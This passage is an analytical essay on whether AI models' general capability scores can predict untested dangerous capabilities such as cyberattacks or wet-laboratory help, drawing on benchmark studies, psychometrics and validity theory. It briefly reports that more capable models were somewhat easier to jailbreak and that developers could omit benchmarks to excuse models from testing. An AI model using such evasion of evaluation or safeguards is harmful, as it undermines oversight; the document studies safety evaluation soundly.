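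The first component captured about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Burnham interprets this component as general capability.

The second component was much weaker, and only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components found in random data. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights to benchmarks on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. A colleague recognized this pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The remaining components were small enough to be noise.

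Burnham then describes two worlds that would produce roughly these results. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

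AI has at times looked narrow and at times general. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, which learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

Burnham sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and long tasks and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though he accepts that such training might also improve other skills.

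*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* offers some evidence for the same explanation. One component accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when most developers were following the same approach of making models bigger. It accounted for 64% among four models released after September 2024, when some developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. This evidence is weak because the second group has only four models.

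In a contingent world, M's low score mostly shows that its developer did less work, or less effective work, on the skills that the benchmarks cover. Few customers pay for help with dangerous pathogens, so skill at that might lag well behind the general score, which would suit M's developer. But security firms pay for help finding software flaws, and a company that served them could raise cyber skill while neglecting everything else. The best evidence for the no-exception premise would then be a record of what M's developer trained it to do.

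### Size and release date

Model size could be a common cause of higher scores on different benchmarks. The usual measure of size is the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Larger models do better on most tests, so scores on different tests would rise together even if the skills tested had nothing else in common.

Kearns examined this using results from 4,395 openly available models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The tests were 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions and identifying the shape that drawing code produces. In an ordinary factor analysis that didn't use model size, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Parameter count alone could explain about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

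Kearns also fitted a curve that predicted each task's score from parameter count, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and correlated the remainders across tasks. The mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for a good part of the correlation, but models that do better than expected for their size on one task still tend to do so on others.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is an illusory stand-in for size, but his results don't fully support this. When he built size into the factor analysis and also rescaled the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. When he only rescaled the scores, the split was almost the same, at 41% and 37%. The rescaling, not the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

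Any adjustment for size is also hard to interpret. Suppose making a model larger raises one general ability, which improves every score, as the realist believes. Subtracting the effect of size would then remove much of the variation in that ability, and the correlations would fall just as they did. So we can't tell from the drop from 0.64 to 0.48 whether size works through one ability or through nineteen. Kearns says his data can't support causal conclusions. Parameter count is also a crude measure of scale, since it leaves out how much data a developer used, and a better measure might lower the correlations further.

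Release date raises the same problem, because newer models benefit from better methods, more data and more computing power. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* adjusted for release date across 19 models and five benchmarks. Removing a straight-line trend over time lowered the mean correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component from 90% to 77%.

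If size drives each skill separately, M's general score is mainly an indirect measure of its size, and predicting the hazard requires knowing how strongly it depends on size. That dependence varies a lot between skills. In Kearns's data, parameter count explained 52% of the variation on a task about funny misspellings of names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard on six benchmarks and found that the general factor rose steadily with size. After they adjusted for that factor, the remaining skill on a broad knowledge test also rose with size, while the remaining skill on two reasoning tests hardly changed. We don't know which of these patterns an untested hazard would follow.

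### Does the score mean the same thing for every test-taker?

To apply any of these results to M, we have to assume that M resembles the models behind them. Psychometricians call the required condition measurement invariance. Two test-takers with the same ability should have the same expected result on a test, whichever group they come from. In the ECI formula, this means a benchmark's difficulty and slope must be the same for both groups.

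The condition clearly fails when people are compared with AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and close to chance on GPQA. Many models show the opposite pattern, so which test is harder depends on the group. The ECI formula gives each benchmark only one difficulty, so it can't fit both groups.

A four-axis version of the index deals with this by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. They cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has a loading for each ability. By late August 2026 the best models were ahead of every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, every human group except average people was still ahead of the best models. These placements are rough, because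 only about 6% of the possible results exist and the calculation needed extra assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as an average person at everything.

A single score may still work among AI models, because most language models acquire their skills in similar ways, while people acquire theirs very differently. But the comparison between people and models shows that a general score can be a poor predictor when a test-taker has an unusual history. We couldn't expect a person and a model with the same general score to do equally well on GPQA.

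M might have an unusual training history. Suppose P, Q and R are general-purpose assistants, while M's developer trained it heavily on reports of software flaws. An ordinary model that scores 130 might then get 12% on known cyberattacks, while M, with the same score of 130, might get much more. We can't tell from that score alone which kind of model M is.

Kearns doubts that the thousands of models in large public datasets form a population in the statistical sense, because companies tend to release only models that did well in internal tests, and because models change so quickly. Hardy and colleagues add that many entries are modified or merged copies of a few originals, so the datasets provide much less independent evidence than thousands of separately developed models would.

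Their data include models that developers had tuned for a particular domain. These models scored lower on the general factor than the study's reference group. The gap was slightly larger than the effect of having a tenth as many parameters. Models with no tuning scored about equally low, so the comparison doesn't prove that specialising reduces a model's general ability. But specialised models can score quite low on the general factor, and a developer might be tempted to skip the dangerous-capability tests for models with such low scores. None of the six benchmarks tested cyberattacks or dangerous biology, so we can't tell from the data how good the specialised models were at either.

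M belongs to the population for this purpose if models with a similar training history follow the same curve as P, Q and R. A developer could check this by testing several other models trained on software flaws. If their cyber results were close to what their general scores predicted, the developer would have much less reason to treat M as an exception.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several explanations fit the same correlations, so we need other evidence to tell them apart. The most direct experiment is to change one skill and see what else changes. For example, AI developers can train a copy of a model on coding alone and compare it with the original on other tasks. They could also write an unusual new test and see whether results on it rise with the general score. We would expect different results depending on which explanation is correct.

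| Explanation | Extra training on coding alone | Results on an unusual new test |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability (the "deep" world) | Unrelated skills improve along with coding | Rise with the general score |
| Overlapping small abilities | Skills that share abilities with coding improve | Rise only if the test shares abilities with the old ones |
| Mutualism | Coding improves first, and linked skills grow faster in later training | Rise only if the skill has links to the others |
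| Developers improving each skill (the "contingent" world) | Coding improves and little else does | Have little relation to the general score |
| Size driving each skill separately | Coding improves and little else does | Rise with the general score, but not among models of equal size |

Real results would be less clear. Coding practice might improve mathematics a little and history not at all, which would fit either overlapping abilities or mutualism. Testing copies of a model saved at several points in training would help distinguish the two. If mutualism is right, a copy with better coding should later gain more in mathematics, as the young people with better vocabularies later gained more in reasoning.

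Burnham suggested the new test, which has to measure something unusual and be uncontaminated, meaning that the models haven't already seen its questions and answers in training. A test built around an invented board game might qualify. The results would cast doubt on the deep world if generally capable models did no better than weak ones, and on the contingent world if they did much better, since no customer had asked for skill at that game. Comparing models of the same size and age would show whether size and age explained the result.

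Burnham sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what developers put in their training data, so a test that seems unusual may be familiar to the models. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, so the tests people hear about may give a distorted picture of how skills correlate. M's developer could avoid the first obstacle for its own model by searching its training data, but to show that the test was equally unfamiliar to P, Q and R, it would need information about their training data from their developers.

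## The instrumentalist reading: prediction only where it has been checked

M's developer may doubt that a general ability exists, or be unable to show that it does, and still want to use M's general score. On the instrumentalist reading this is reasonable. The score is a tool for summarizing results and predicting new ones, and we can trust its predictions where people have compared them with actual results. Sailors can use a tide table without knowing that the moon causes tides. But a table compiled from records at a few ports doesn't cover a harbour where nobody has kept records, and this reading likewise gives us no grounds to trust the score's predictions about a dangerous capability if nobody has checked predictions of that kind.

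### Using a theory without believing it

The best-known philosophical model for this attitude is constructive empiricism, which Bas van Fraassen set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* contrasts it with scientific realism. Realists think science aims at a literally true account of the world, including the parts nobody can observe, and that accepting a theory means believing it. Van Fraassen thinks science aims only at "empirically adequate" theories, whose claims about observable things are true. Accepting a theory then means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. A physicist can use the theory of electrons to design experiments while staying agnostic about whether electrons exist.

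Someone who took this attitude to the ECI formula would use it to predict benchmark results and leave open whether the capability C is a real property of models. Van Fraassen isn't strictly an instrumentalist, because he takes what a theory says about unobservable things literally, without believing it, whereas instrumentalists reinterpret it. The difference hardly matters to M's developer, because neither view requires believing in the underlying ability.

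Van Fraassen also answers the argument that a theory's successful predictions would be a coincidence unless it described something real. Scientists drop theories that predict badly, so the ones they keep are those that have predicted well. Researchers would presumably also drop a capability index that kept ranking models wrongly. This explains why an index in use has a good record without assuming that it measures a real ability, but it gives no reason to expect the index to predict well on kinds of task that played no part in the selection.

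Constructive empiricism, however, also covers unchecked predictions, because an empirically adequate theory must be right about everything observable, including things nobody has observed yet. If M ever takes the test of known cyberattacks, its result will be observable, so a developer who fully accepts the formula is already committed to its prediction. The philosopher Gideon Rosen objected that our evidence fits the claim that a theory is right about everything observed so far just as well as the claim that it is right about everything observable. Van Fraassen and Bradley Monton replied that good scientists run experiments to produce things nobody has seen, which would be pointless if science aimed only to describe past observations. That may be a good account of what science aims at, but a company deciding whether to skip a test needs to know what to believe now.

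A draft book chapter with the same title, *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), argues that van Fraassen's view rests on scepticism about induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. It also criticises the view for giving no guidance on which theories deserve acceptance. If we couldn't reason from observed cases, we would have no more grounds to trust the score on a well-studied cyber test than on a new one. An instrumentalist about general scores should take from van Fraassen only the agnosticism about the underlying ability, because working out where the score is reliable requires ordinary inductive evidence.

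### Three ways to leave the validated domain

The validated domain of a general score consists of the kinds of task and model, and the range of ability, for which researchers have checked its predictions. Interpolation is prediction inside this domain, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. A prediction can be an extrapolation in only one of these respects.

Suppose nobody has tested any model on wet-laboratory help, meaning guiding someone through practical work with cells or microbes. The table shows where this case and three others fall on the three axes.

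| Prediction | Kind of task | Kind of model | Level of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| M on known cyberattacks, after ordinary training | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| M on known cyberattacks, after heavy training on software flaws | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| A new model with a general score of 170 on known cyberattacks | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| M on wet-laboratory help | Outside | Inside | Inside |

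A model's level of ability matters because we can estimate its result from tested models with similar general scores. P has a general score of 120 and got 5% on known cyberattacks, and Q has a score of 140 and got 27%. If results on this test rise with the general score, an ordinary model at 130 should get between 5% and 27%, whatever the exact shape of the curve. The formula predicts 12%, and even if that is somewhat wrong, such a model should still fall well short of a 50% threshold.

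No tested model scores higher than a model at 170. The formula predicts that this model would get 88%, but that assumes the curve keeps the same shape beyond R's score of 150. Perhaps the remaining tasks are much harder and the model would get 60%.

A model well behind the frontier is usually in M's position, because stronger models have already taken the test. This makes an inability argument about a weak model, such as the claim that an ordinary model at 130 falls short, easier to defend than a forecast of what a record-breaking model will do.

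If a model is outside the checked range on one axis, having a general ability score inside the range doesn't make up for it. We can infer little about M from P and Q if M's developer trained it heavily on software flaws. Even two models with no obvious speciality can reach 130 in very different ways. One might be a large model from 2024, and the other a small model from 2026 trained on a stronger model's answers. They count as the same kind only if one curve fits both.

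### What a score entitles us to conclude

For decades, psychologists have studied which conclusions a test score can justify, a field called validity theory. In Michael Kane's approach, validity is a property of a particular interpretation or use of a score, not of the test itself. For example, an arithmetic test might be a good basis for deciding who needs extra lessons but a poor one for choosing airline pilots.

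Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to AI benchmarks. They represent every conclusion from a score as

measurement + assumptions → conclusion

A researcher first states the intended conclusion precisely, then lists the conditions under which it would follow, collects evidence for and against each, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison with a bridge of several spans, where one broken span can make the bridge useless.

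Four of the steps they distinguish are relevant to M.

| Step | What it would mean for M | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | M would get about 25% on fresh questions like those in its coding benchmark | The questions are representative and numerous enough, and M didn't see them in training |
| Extrapolation | M would do similarly on other relevant tests | Results stay stable across related tasks, data and ways of scoring |
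| Conceptualization | M is weak at coding in general | The benchmarks capture what matters in coding |
| Decision | The developer may skip the cyber test | The rule for skipping tests reflects the costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no harmful side effects |

Each step needs its own evidence. We could know M's coding ability precisely and still have no good reason to skip the cyber test. The condition about side effects is also easy to overlook. If a low general score excused a model from testing, developers would have a reason to leave out benchmarks their models do well on.

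Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to measure progress in computer vision. Reported error rates on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. To find out whether this progress was specific to the benchmark, Recht and colleagues collected new photographs using the original method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, but their ranking stayed the same. In another study, 16 models trained on ImageNet kept almost exactly the same order on other image-classification tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that rankings carry over to other tests much better than scores do.

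A hazard threshold is a level of performance, but M's developer can use a ranking to show that M falls below it if a stronger model has taken the test and fallen short. Q got 27% on known cyberattacks, so if M would rank below Q, M is below the 50% threshold too. The developer doesn't need the formula's exact prediction for this. The same argument doesn't work for wet-laboratory help, because we don't know how dangerous Q is there.

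Freiesleben and Zezulka's other example, like an inability argument, involves a conclusion drawn from poor results. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 statistical models to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. The poor results on these six outcomes did not extend to every other outcome. A later study of people in their 40s reached 0.53 on the same scale for hourly wages, although it predicted total income poorly. Freiesleben and Zezulka do not accept that people's lives are inherently unpredictable, only that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalized people.

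Evidence for these steps is often missing in AI research. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A general score built from many benchmarks can average out some of their individual faults, but not the faults they share.

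### Networks of laws

M's developer is in much the same position as a counsellor in Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). The counsellor has to use a client's psychological test result to predict the client's behaviour in a situation where nobody knows how the test correlates with behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl think this is possible if the test measures a concept that belongs to a "nomological network", a system of laws connecting theoretical concepts to one another and to things we can observe.

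In their example, a test correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a person's tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly the person thinks after painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class or career aims, which rules out some rival interpretations. If these results fit the current theory of anxiety, the counsellor can use the theory to predict how the client will behave in other threatening situations.

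The concept of anxiety gets its meaning from its place in the network. Similarly, physicists have to measure the heat of the sun and of a gas in a room in completely different ways, but they call both "temperature" because their theory connects the two. Cronbach and Meehl add that our confidence in such a connection should depend on how much evidence supports that part of the network. The theory of heat has a great deal of support, whereas a theory connecting mathematics benchmarks to laboratory work would start with very little.

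*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends this approach for language models. Borsboom's account of validity requires that an ability exist and cause the results, which Freiesleben thinks is hard to defend for language models. Kane's account avoids that problem but offers little help in defining an ability such as reasoning. A nomological network can define reasoning by its relations to particular tasks and other abilities, without assuming a hidden cause.

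Under this proposal, researchers would draw up the network before writing benchmarks. They would then check whether scores rise together where the theory predicts a connection and are unrelated where it predicts none. Psychologists struggle to do this on a large scale because people have limited time for tests, but a language model can take hundreds. If the results contradict the network, either the benchmarks or the theory could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

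A network for M might connect wet-laboratory help to knowledge of biology, diagnosing failed experiments, and giving instructions a novice can follow. This is the realist's task analysis without the claim that one ability underlies all the skills. The loading of the whole task remains just as unknown, and the network only shows exactly which connection lacks evidence.

### Is exploit development a kind of coding?

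The instrumentalist trusts predictions only for the kinds of task on which they have been checked, but it is often unclear whether a task belongs to one of those kinds. If writing exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) is a kind of coding, M's coding benchmark already partly covers it, but if it is a separate kind of task, M's developer is extrapolating. Since the same task can be described either way, a developer could choose the description that makes a test seem unnecessary.

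Cronbach and Meehl show how a reasonable description can mislead. They imagine a researcher who builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Four of them (vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and finding similarities) correlate with one another. The other three, which include reaction time and dividing a line in half, don't correlate with anything. The researcher decides that intelligence must be skill with words, and further evidence seems to support this. But a coloured-block puzzle, which the tester explains entirely by mime, turns out to be closely related to the factor the four parts share. The researcher had found a real cluster of tests but described it wrongly, and so drew its boundary in the wrong place.

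The opposite mistake is to assume that everything under one label behaves alike. Bean and colleagues discuss benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics competition. Because the competition bans calculators, its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Language models have more trouble with large numbers, so results on these questions don't predict how well a model handles arithmetic in general. Someone who assumed they did, because both tasks are called "arithmetic", would leave the validated domain without noticing.

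The best way to settle whether exploit development counts as coding is to compare results. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a proposal that a new test may be credited with an old test's record of predictions if it predicts people's scores on the old test. They accept this only when the two tests correlate so closely that almost none of the reliable variation in either is independent of the other. By this standard, exploit development counts as coding if models' results on the two are nearly interchangeable. A correlation of 0.7 would not be enough, since it leaves about half the variation in one unexplained by the other.

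This answer works only if some models have been tested on exploit development. M's developer can then use their results directly, and it no longer matters much what we call the task. If no model has been tested, there are no results to settle the question, and the conclusion depends entirely on the label we choose, which can't be evidence about M.

The distinction is useful even though its boundary is unclear. Van Fraassen argues that "observable" is a vague word but still useful, because some things are clearly observable and others clearly aren't. If a general score already predicts results on a familiar type of hacking puzzle, new puzzles of that type are clearly inside its validated domain, while helping a novice keep a virus alive in a laboratory is clearly outside it. For cases in between, a cautious developer should assume that the task is outside until someone has checked.

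### Learning from predictions in new domains

An instrumentalist can still make predictions outside the validated domain, though. If a score has predicted results correctly in ten new domains, as in the realist's example, an instrumentalist can generalize from that record and expect a good prediction in an eleventh, without claiming anything about an underlying ability.

How much confidence this justifies depends partly on how many domains have been checked. A score that fails in 26% of all possible new domains would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten of a random sample (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten successes therefore can't rule out a failure rate of a quarter, which might be acceptable for choosing a chatbot but not for concluding that a model can't help with biological weapons.

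The ten domains also wouldn't be a random sample. Researchers tend to build tests for skills that are easy to test, such as answering exam questions or writing short programs. Wet-lab help and new kinds of cyberattack are untested partly because good tests of them are hard, slow or dangerous to build. So the domains where we most want to rely on the record probably differ from the ones that produced it.

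Psychologists who study hiring have the longest experience with this kind of reasoning. They once believed that a test's validity, meaning its correlation with job performance, depended on the job and workplace, so an employer needed a local study before using a test. From 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter challenged this belief with validity generalization, a method of combining many studies and correcting for their statistical flaws to determine whether a test predicts job performance "regardless of situation or setting" (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011).

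The central argument against relying on local studies was that small studies produce very different results by chance, which Schmidt (1993) says the supporters of local studies had failed to understand. If the true correlation were 0.25 in every workplace, studies of 50 workers each would typically find correlations between about zero and 0.5. An employer could easily mistake this variation for a real difference between workplaces. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *2007-2008 James McKeen Cattell Fellow Award*, which honoured Schmidt, these findings led the field to change its view and accept that validity generalizes widely.

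Supporters of the US Department of Labor's single set of aptitude tests used validity generalization to justify using it for jobs across the whole economy. The National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989) evaluated that justification, which closely parallels using a general score for untested tasks because it relied on the tests' record in some jobs to support their use in others.

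In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter put the average correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered this estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found only 0.22 in data from this century. Suppose test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, and an employer hires the higher scorer of two random applicants. The employer would get the better worker about 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.51, 60% with 0.31 and 57% with 0.22, compared with 50% from tossing a coin.

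Most of the change from 0.51 to 0.31 came from a correction for range restriction. If a company hires only applicants with high scores, its workers' scores are close together, and the correlation with performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that the size of the adjustment was based on studies that tested applicants and followed them after hiring. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom companies had usually chosen in some other way, so their scores were much less restricted. Applying the large adjustment to those studies inflated the estimated correlation.

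This mistake was itself an unchecked extrapolation, because researchers had measured the adjustment in one kind of study and assumed it held in another. The error went unnoticed for decades in a field full of statisticians, and one reviewer asked Sackett and colleagues why they hadn't published the point 40 years earlier.

The broad claim that mental ability predicts performance in most jobs still holds. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.14, which puts it above 0.13 in about nine settings out of ten. But the originally estimated size of the effect turned out to be wrong. An employer can do well on average with a modest correlation, but M's developer needs to know how far one model is from a threshold, so an error in the estimated correlation could overturn the conclusion.

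Tests that resemble the job also rank higher in the revised figures. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions, now come first with an average of 0.42, followed by tests of job knowledge at 0.40. Both used to be level with or slightly behind general mental ability. For AI models, this suggests that a direct test of a dangerous skill would usually be more informative than a general score. The comparison is loose, though, because AI models differ from one another far more than job applicants do, so their general scores may well predict much better.

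Some psychologists think the new figures understate the importance of mental ability. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023) points out that the studies mostly measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and asks how valid those ratings are. If supervisors judge badly, a test that predicts real performance well can still predict their ratings poorly. AI researchers face the same problem when they check predictions against hacking puzzles and written biology questions. A general score that predicts those results perfectly might still poorly predict what an attacker could do with the model.

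### Where the two readings disagree in practice

For known cyberattacks, a realist and an instrumentalist would both ask M's developer for cyber results from models with general scores near 130, and for a record of M's training to show that M is an ordinary model of its kind. The realist would still need both, because believing in an underlying ability doesn't replace this evidence.

Realists and instrumentalists disagree about whether M could help with wet-laboratory work. If a realist had established that general ability exists, contributes to this skill, is necessary for it and still matters in the new domain, they could conclude that M is too weak to help. An instrumentalist would call the question open, or at most make a rough forecast from how well the score has predicted performance in other new domains. In a safety case, an open question counts against the developer, who would have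 to test M or rely on safeguards instead.

But the realist can hardly establish the last two of those claims without testing how well models help with laboratory work. Suppose models with low general scores were trained intensively on laboratory problems and still couldn't help a novice. A realist would take this as evidence that general ability is necessary, while an instrumentalist would extend the validated domain to include this kind of task and specially trained models, because the score's prediction had held for both.

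The two readings therefore lead to different decisions mainly before anyone has run such tests. Testing P, Q and R on laboratory help would bring that task inside the validated domain for ordinary models scoring between 120 and 150, including M.

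## How well general scores predict results on tests left out

The dependence premise is that models at or below a given general score do not reach the hazard threshold. The most direct test is to hide some results, predict them from the rest, and measure the error. Researchers have done this fairly thoroughly for ordinary benchmarks. The evidence is patchier for dangerous capabilities, though much better for cyberattacks than for biology.

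### Hiding one benchmark at a time

The most careful study of this kind is Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026). Zhu took 96 model configurations from a public leaderboard in July 2026, each consisting of one model at one setting of reasoning effort. All 96 had results on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work. In GDPval, for instance, models do professional tasks and are rated by which outputs judges prefer. In τ³-Banking, a model handles a simulated bank customer's requests.

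Zhu predicted each model's GDPval score from its average result on the other eleven benchmarks. Zhu split the models into five groups, used four to learn how GDPval scores rise with that average, and predicted the scores of the fifth. Repeating this for each group gave every model a prediction made without its own GDPval result. Zhu did the same for the other three economic benchmarks and tried basing the predictions on several kinds of information.

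| Basis for the prediction | Variation explained (R²) | Typical error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.459 | 0.741 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.771 | 0.474 |
| First of three factors | 0.110 | 0.950 |
| All three factors | 0.808 | 0.433 |
| All three factors plus facts about the model | 0.800 | 0.438 |

A single general score predicts well, accounting for 77% of the variation on tests it didn't include. Guessing the average for every model would give an R² of 0 and an error of about 1 standard deviation. The general score's typical error is still almost half a standard deviation, which matters more for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold than for ranking models.

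Giving each model three scores instead of one helps a little. The gain held whether Zhu used two, three, four or five factors, but it depended on the prediction method. The best figures come from ridge regression, a cautious way of fitting a straight line. With two methods built from decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, the three factors did clearly worse than the plain average. The linear result deserves more weight, because the trees were less accurate to begin with and 96 models are not many to learn cut-offs from. But M's developer shouldn't rely much on an improvement that reverses when the method changes.

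The surprising figure in the table is the 0.110 for the first factor alone. Although this is the dominant factor, it predicted results far worse than a simple average did. Zhu notes that the calculation estimates this factor poorly when benchmarks are as similar as these. A developer therefore needs to know how well the particular score it uses has predicted results, because another summary of the same benchmarks might predict them much less well.

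All of these predictions relied on other models' results on the hidden benchmark. Zhu removed GDPval from the predictors, but still used the GDPval scores of four groups of models to estimate how steeply GDPval rises with the average. M's case is similar for known cyberattacks, because P, Q and R have results on them. The R² of 0.771 gives no evidence of how well general scores predict new kinds of cyberattack, because no model has been tested on those.

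### Close relatives and release dates

Even for known cyberattacks, the figure probably overstates how accurately M's results could be predicted. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. The predictors for Terminal-Bench v2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, also included a harder related benchmark, Terminal-Bench Hard. Zhu says hiding all the economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test, but did not run it. M's developer faces the stricter case, since M has taken mathematics and coding tests but no cyber test of any kind.

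Age is the other complication, since newer models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release timing and scale explained 46% of the variation without any benchmark results. When Zhu subtracted a straight-line trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty range for that change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the size of the effect is unclear. Zhu made this adjustment only when studying how the benchmarks group together, not in the prediction test, so the test doesn't show how well the average predicts among models of the same age.

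Epoch AI also warns that its correlations between benchmarks can be high because the models tested differ so widely in capability. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. A benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 can more easily produce a different ranking from the others. Epoch AI also correlated each benchmark with its general index and found a median of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Every benchmark feeds into the index, which raises these correlations, but at least one was still weak.

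This matters for M if its score is typical of models from a different period. A score of 130 was typical of a leading model in mid-2024. If M is a small model from late 2026, it has the same general score as those older models but may have been trained on newer data. Studies so far have mostly covered models whose scores were typical for their age, so they provide little evidence on whether age or score would better predict M's cyber result.

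Predictions can also be far off for models with no obvious speciality. Zhu used three factors to predict GDPval results with an R² of 0.88, but a version of Grok 4.3 with reasoning switched off scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models that fell furthest below theirs.

### Hazardous knowledge

GDPval does not measure dangerous capabilities. The best-known figures on those come from *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), whose main concern was companies passing off general progress as progress on safety. The researchers computed a general score for 26 chat models from twelve ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely dozens of supposed safety measures tracked it. These included the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone attack computer systems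 or make biological or chemical weapons.

On WMDP, the rank correlations with the general score were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cyber. The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues rescored every test so that a higher score meant a safer model, which gave models with more hazardous knowledge lower scores. Hazardous knowledge itself therefore had a strong positive correlation with general ability. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that aim to measure much the same thing.

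These results are encouraging evidence for the dependence premise, but they are dated. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024, a range so wide that almost any two knowledge tests would rank them similarly. Training compute tracked the WMDP results about as well as the general score did (91.1%, 83.0% and 85.7%), so the general score may have worked mainly as a proxy for scale. A rank correlation also measures only how similarly two tests order the models, so it can be 100% even if every model is over the threshold.

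The same study also found that two tests with the same label can have loadings of opposite sign, which makes the loading of an untested hazard harder to guess. Ren and colleagues looked at several tests of "adversarial robustness", meaning how well a model copes with inputs designed to trip it up. Scores on ANLI, a set of language puzzles that people wrote to fool earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5% with general ability. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, the correlation was between −28% and −43%, so more capable models were if anything somewhat easier to misuse. Ren and colleagues say that plausible verbal arguments had been a poor guide to which tests would follow general ability, and recommend measuring the correlation every time.

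### Forecasting what agents can do

Answering questions about cyberattacks is very different from carrying one out. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto came closer to predicting the latter in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They reduced the ordinary benchmark results of about 100 public models to a few components and fitted S-shaped curves linking those components to harder tasks. They could predict how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents, which have to take a series of actions, from benchmarks that contained no agent tasks. This goes some way towards the stricter test that Zhu did not run, because none of the predictors were closely related to the target.

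In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tried to forecast how well future models would do on agent tests. They compared six methods on past data from 38 models, then made their forecasts with a two-step method. It predicted a model's general rating from its release date, then predicted its agent score from that rating. The ratings were based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The agent tests included SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software, and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles.

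For SWE-bench Verified, they forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would reach 87% and ordinary agents with little elicitation would reach 54%. The best published result at that point was 80.9%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. The 87% forecast was therefore slightly high, but respectable for one made a year ahead. Cybench is harder to use as a check because the strongest model had essentially reached the maximum score by April 2026, and scores that high can't show whether the underlying trend sped up.

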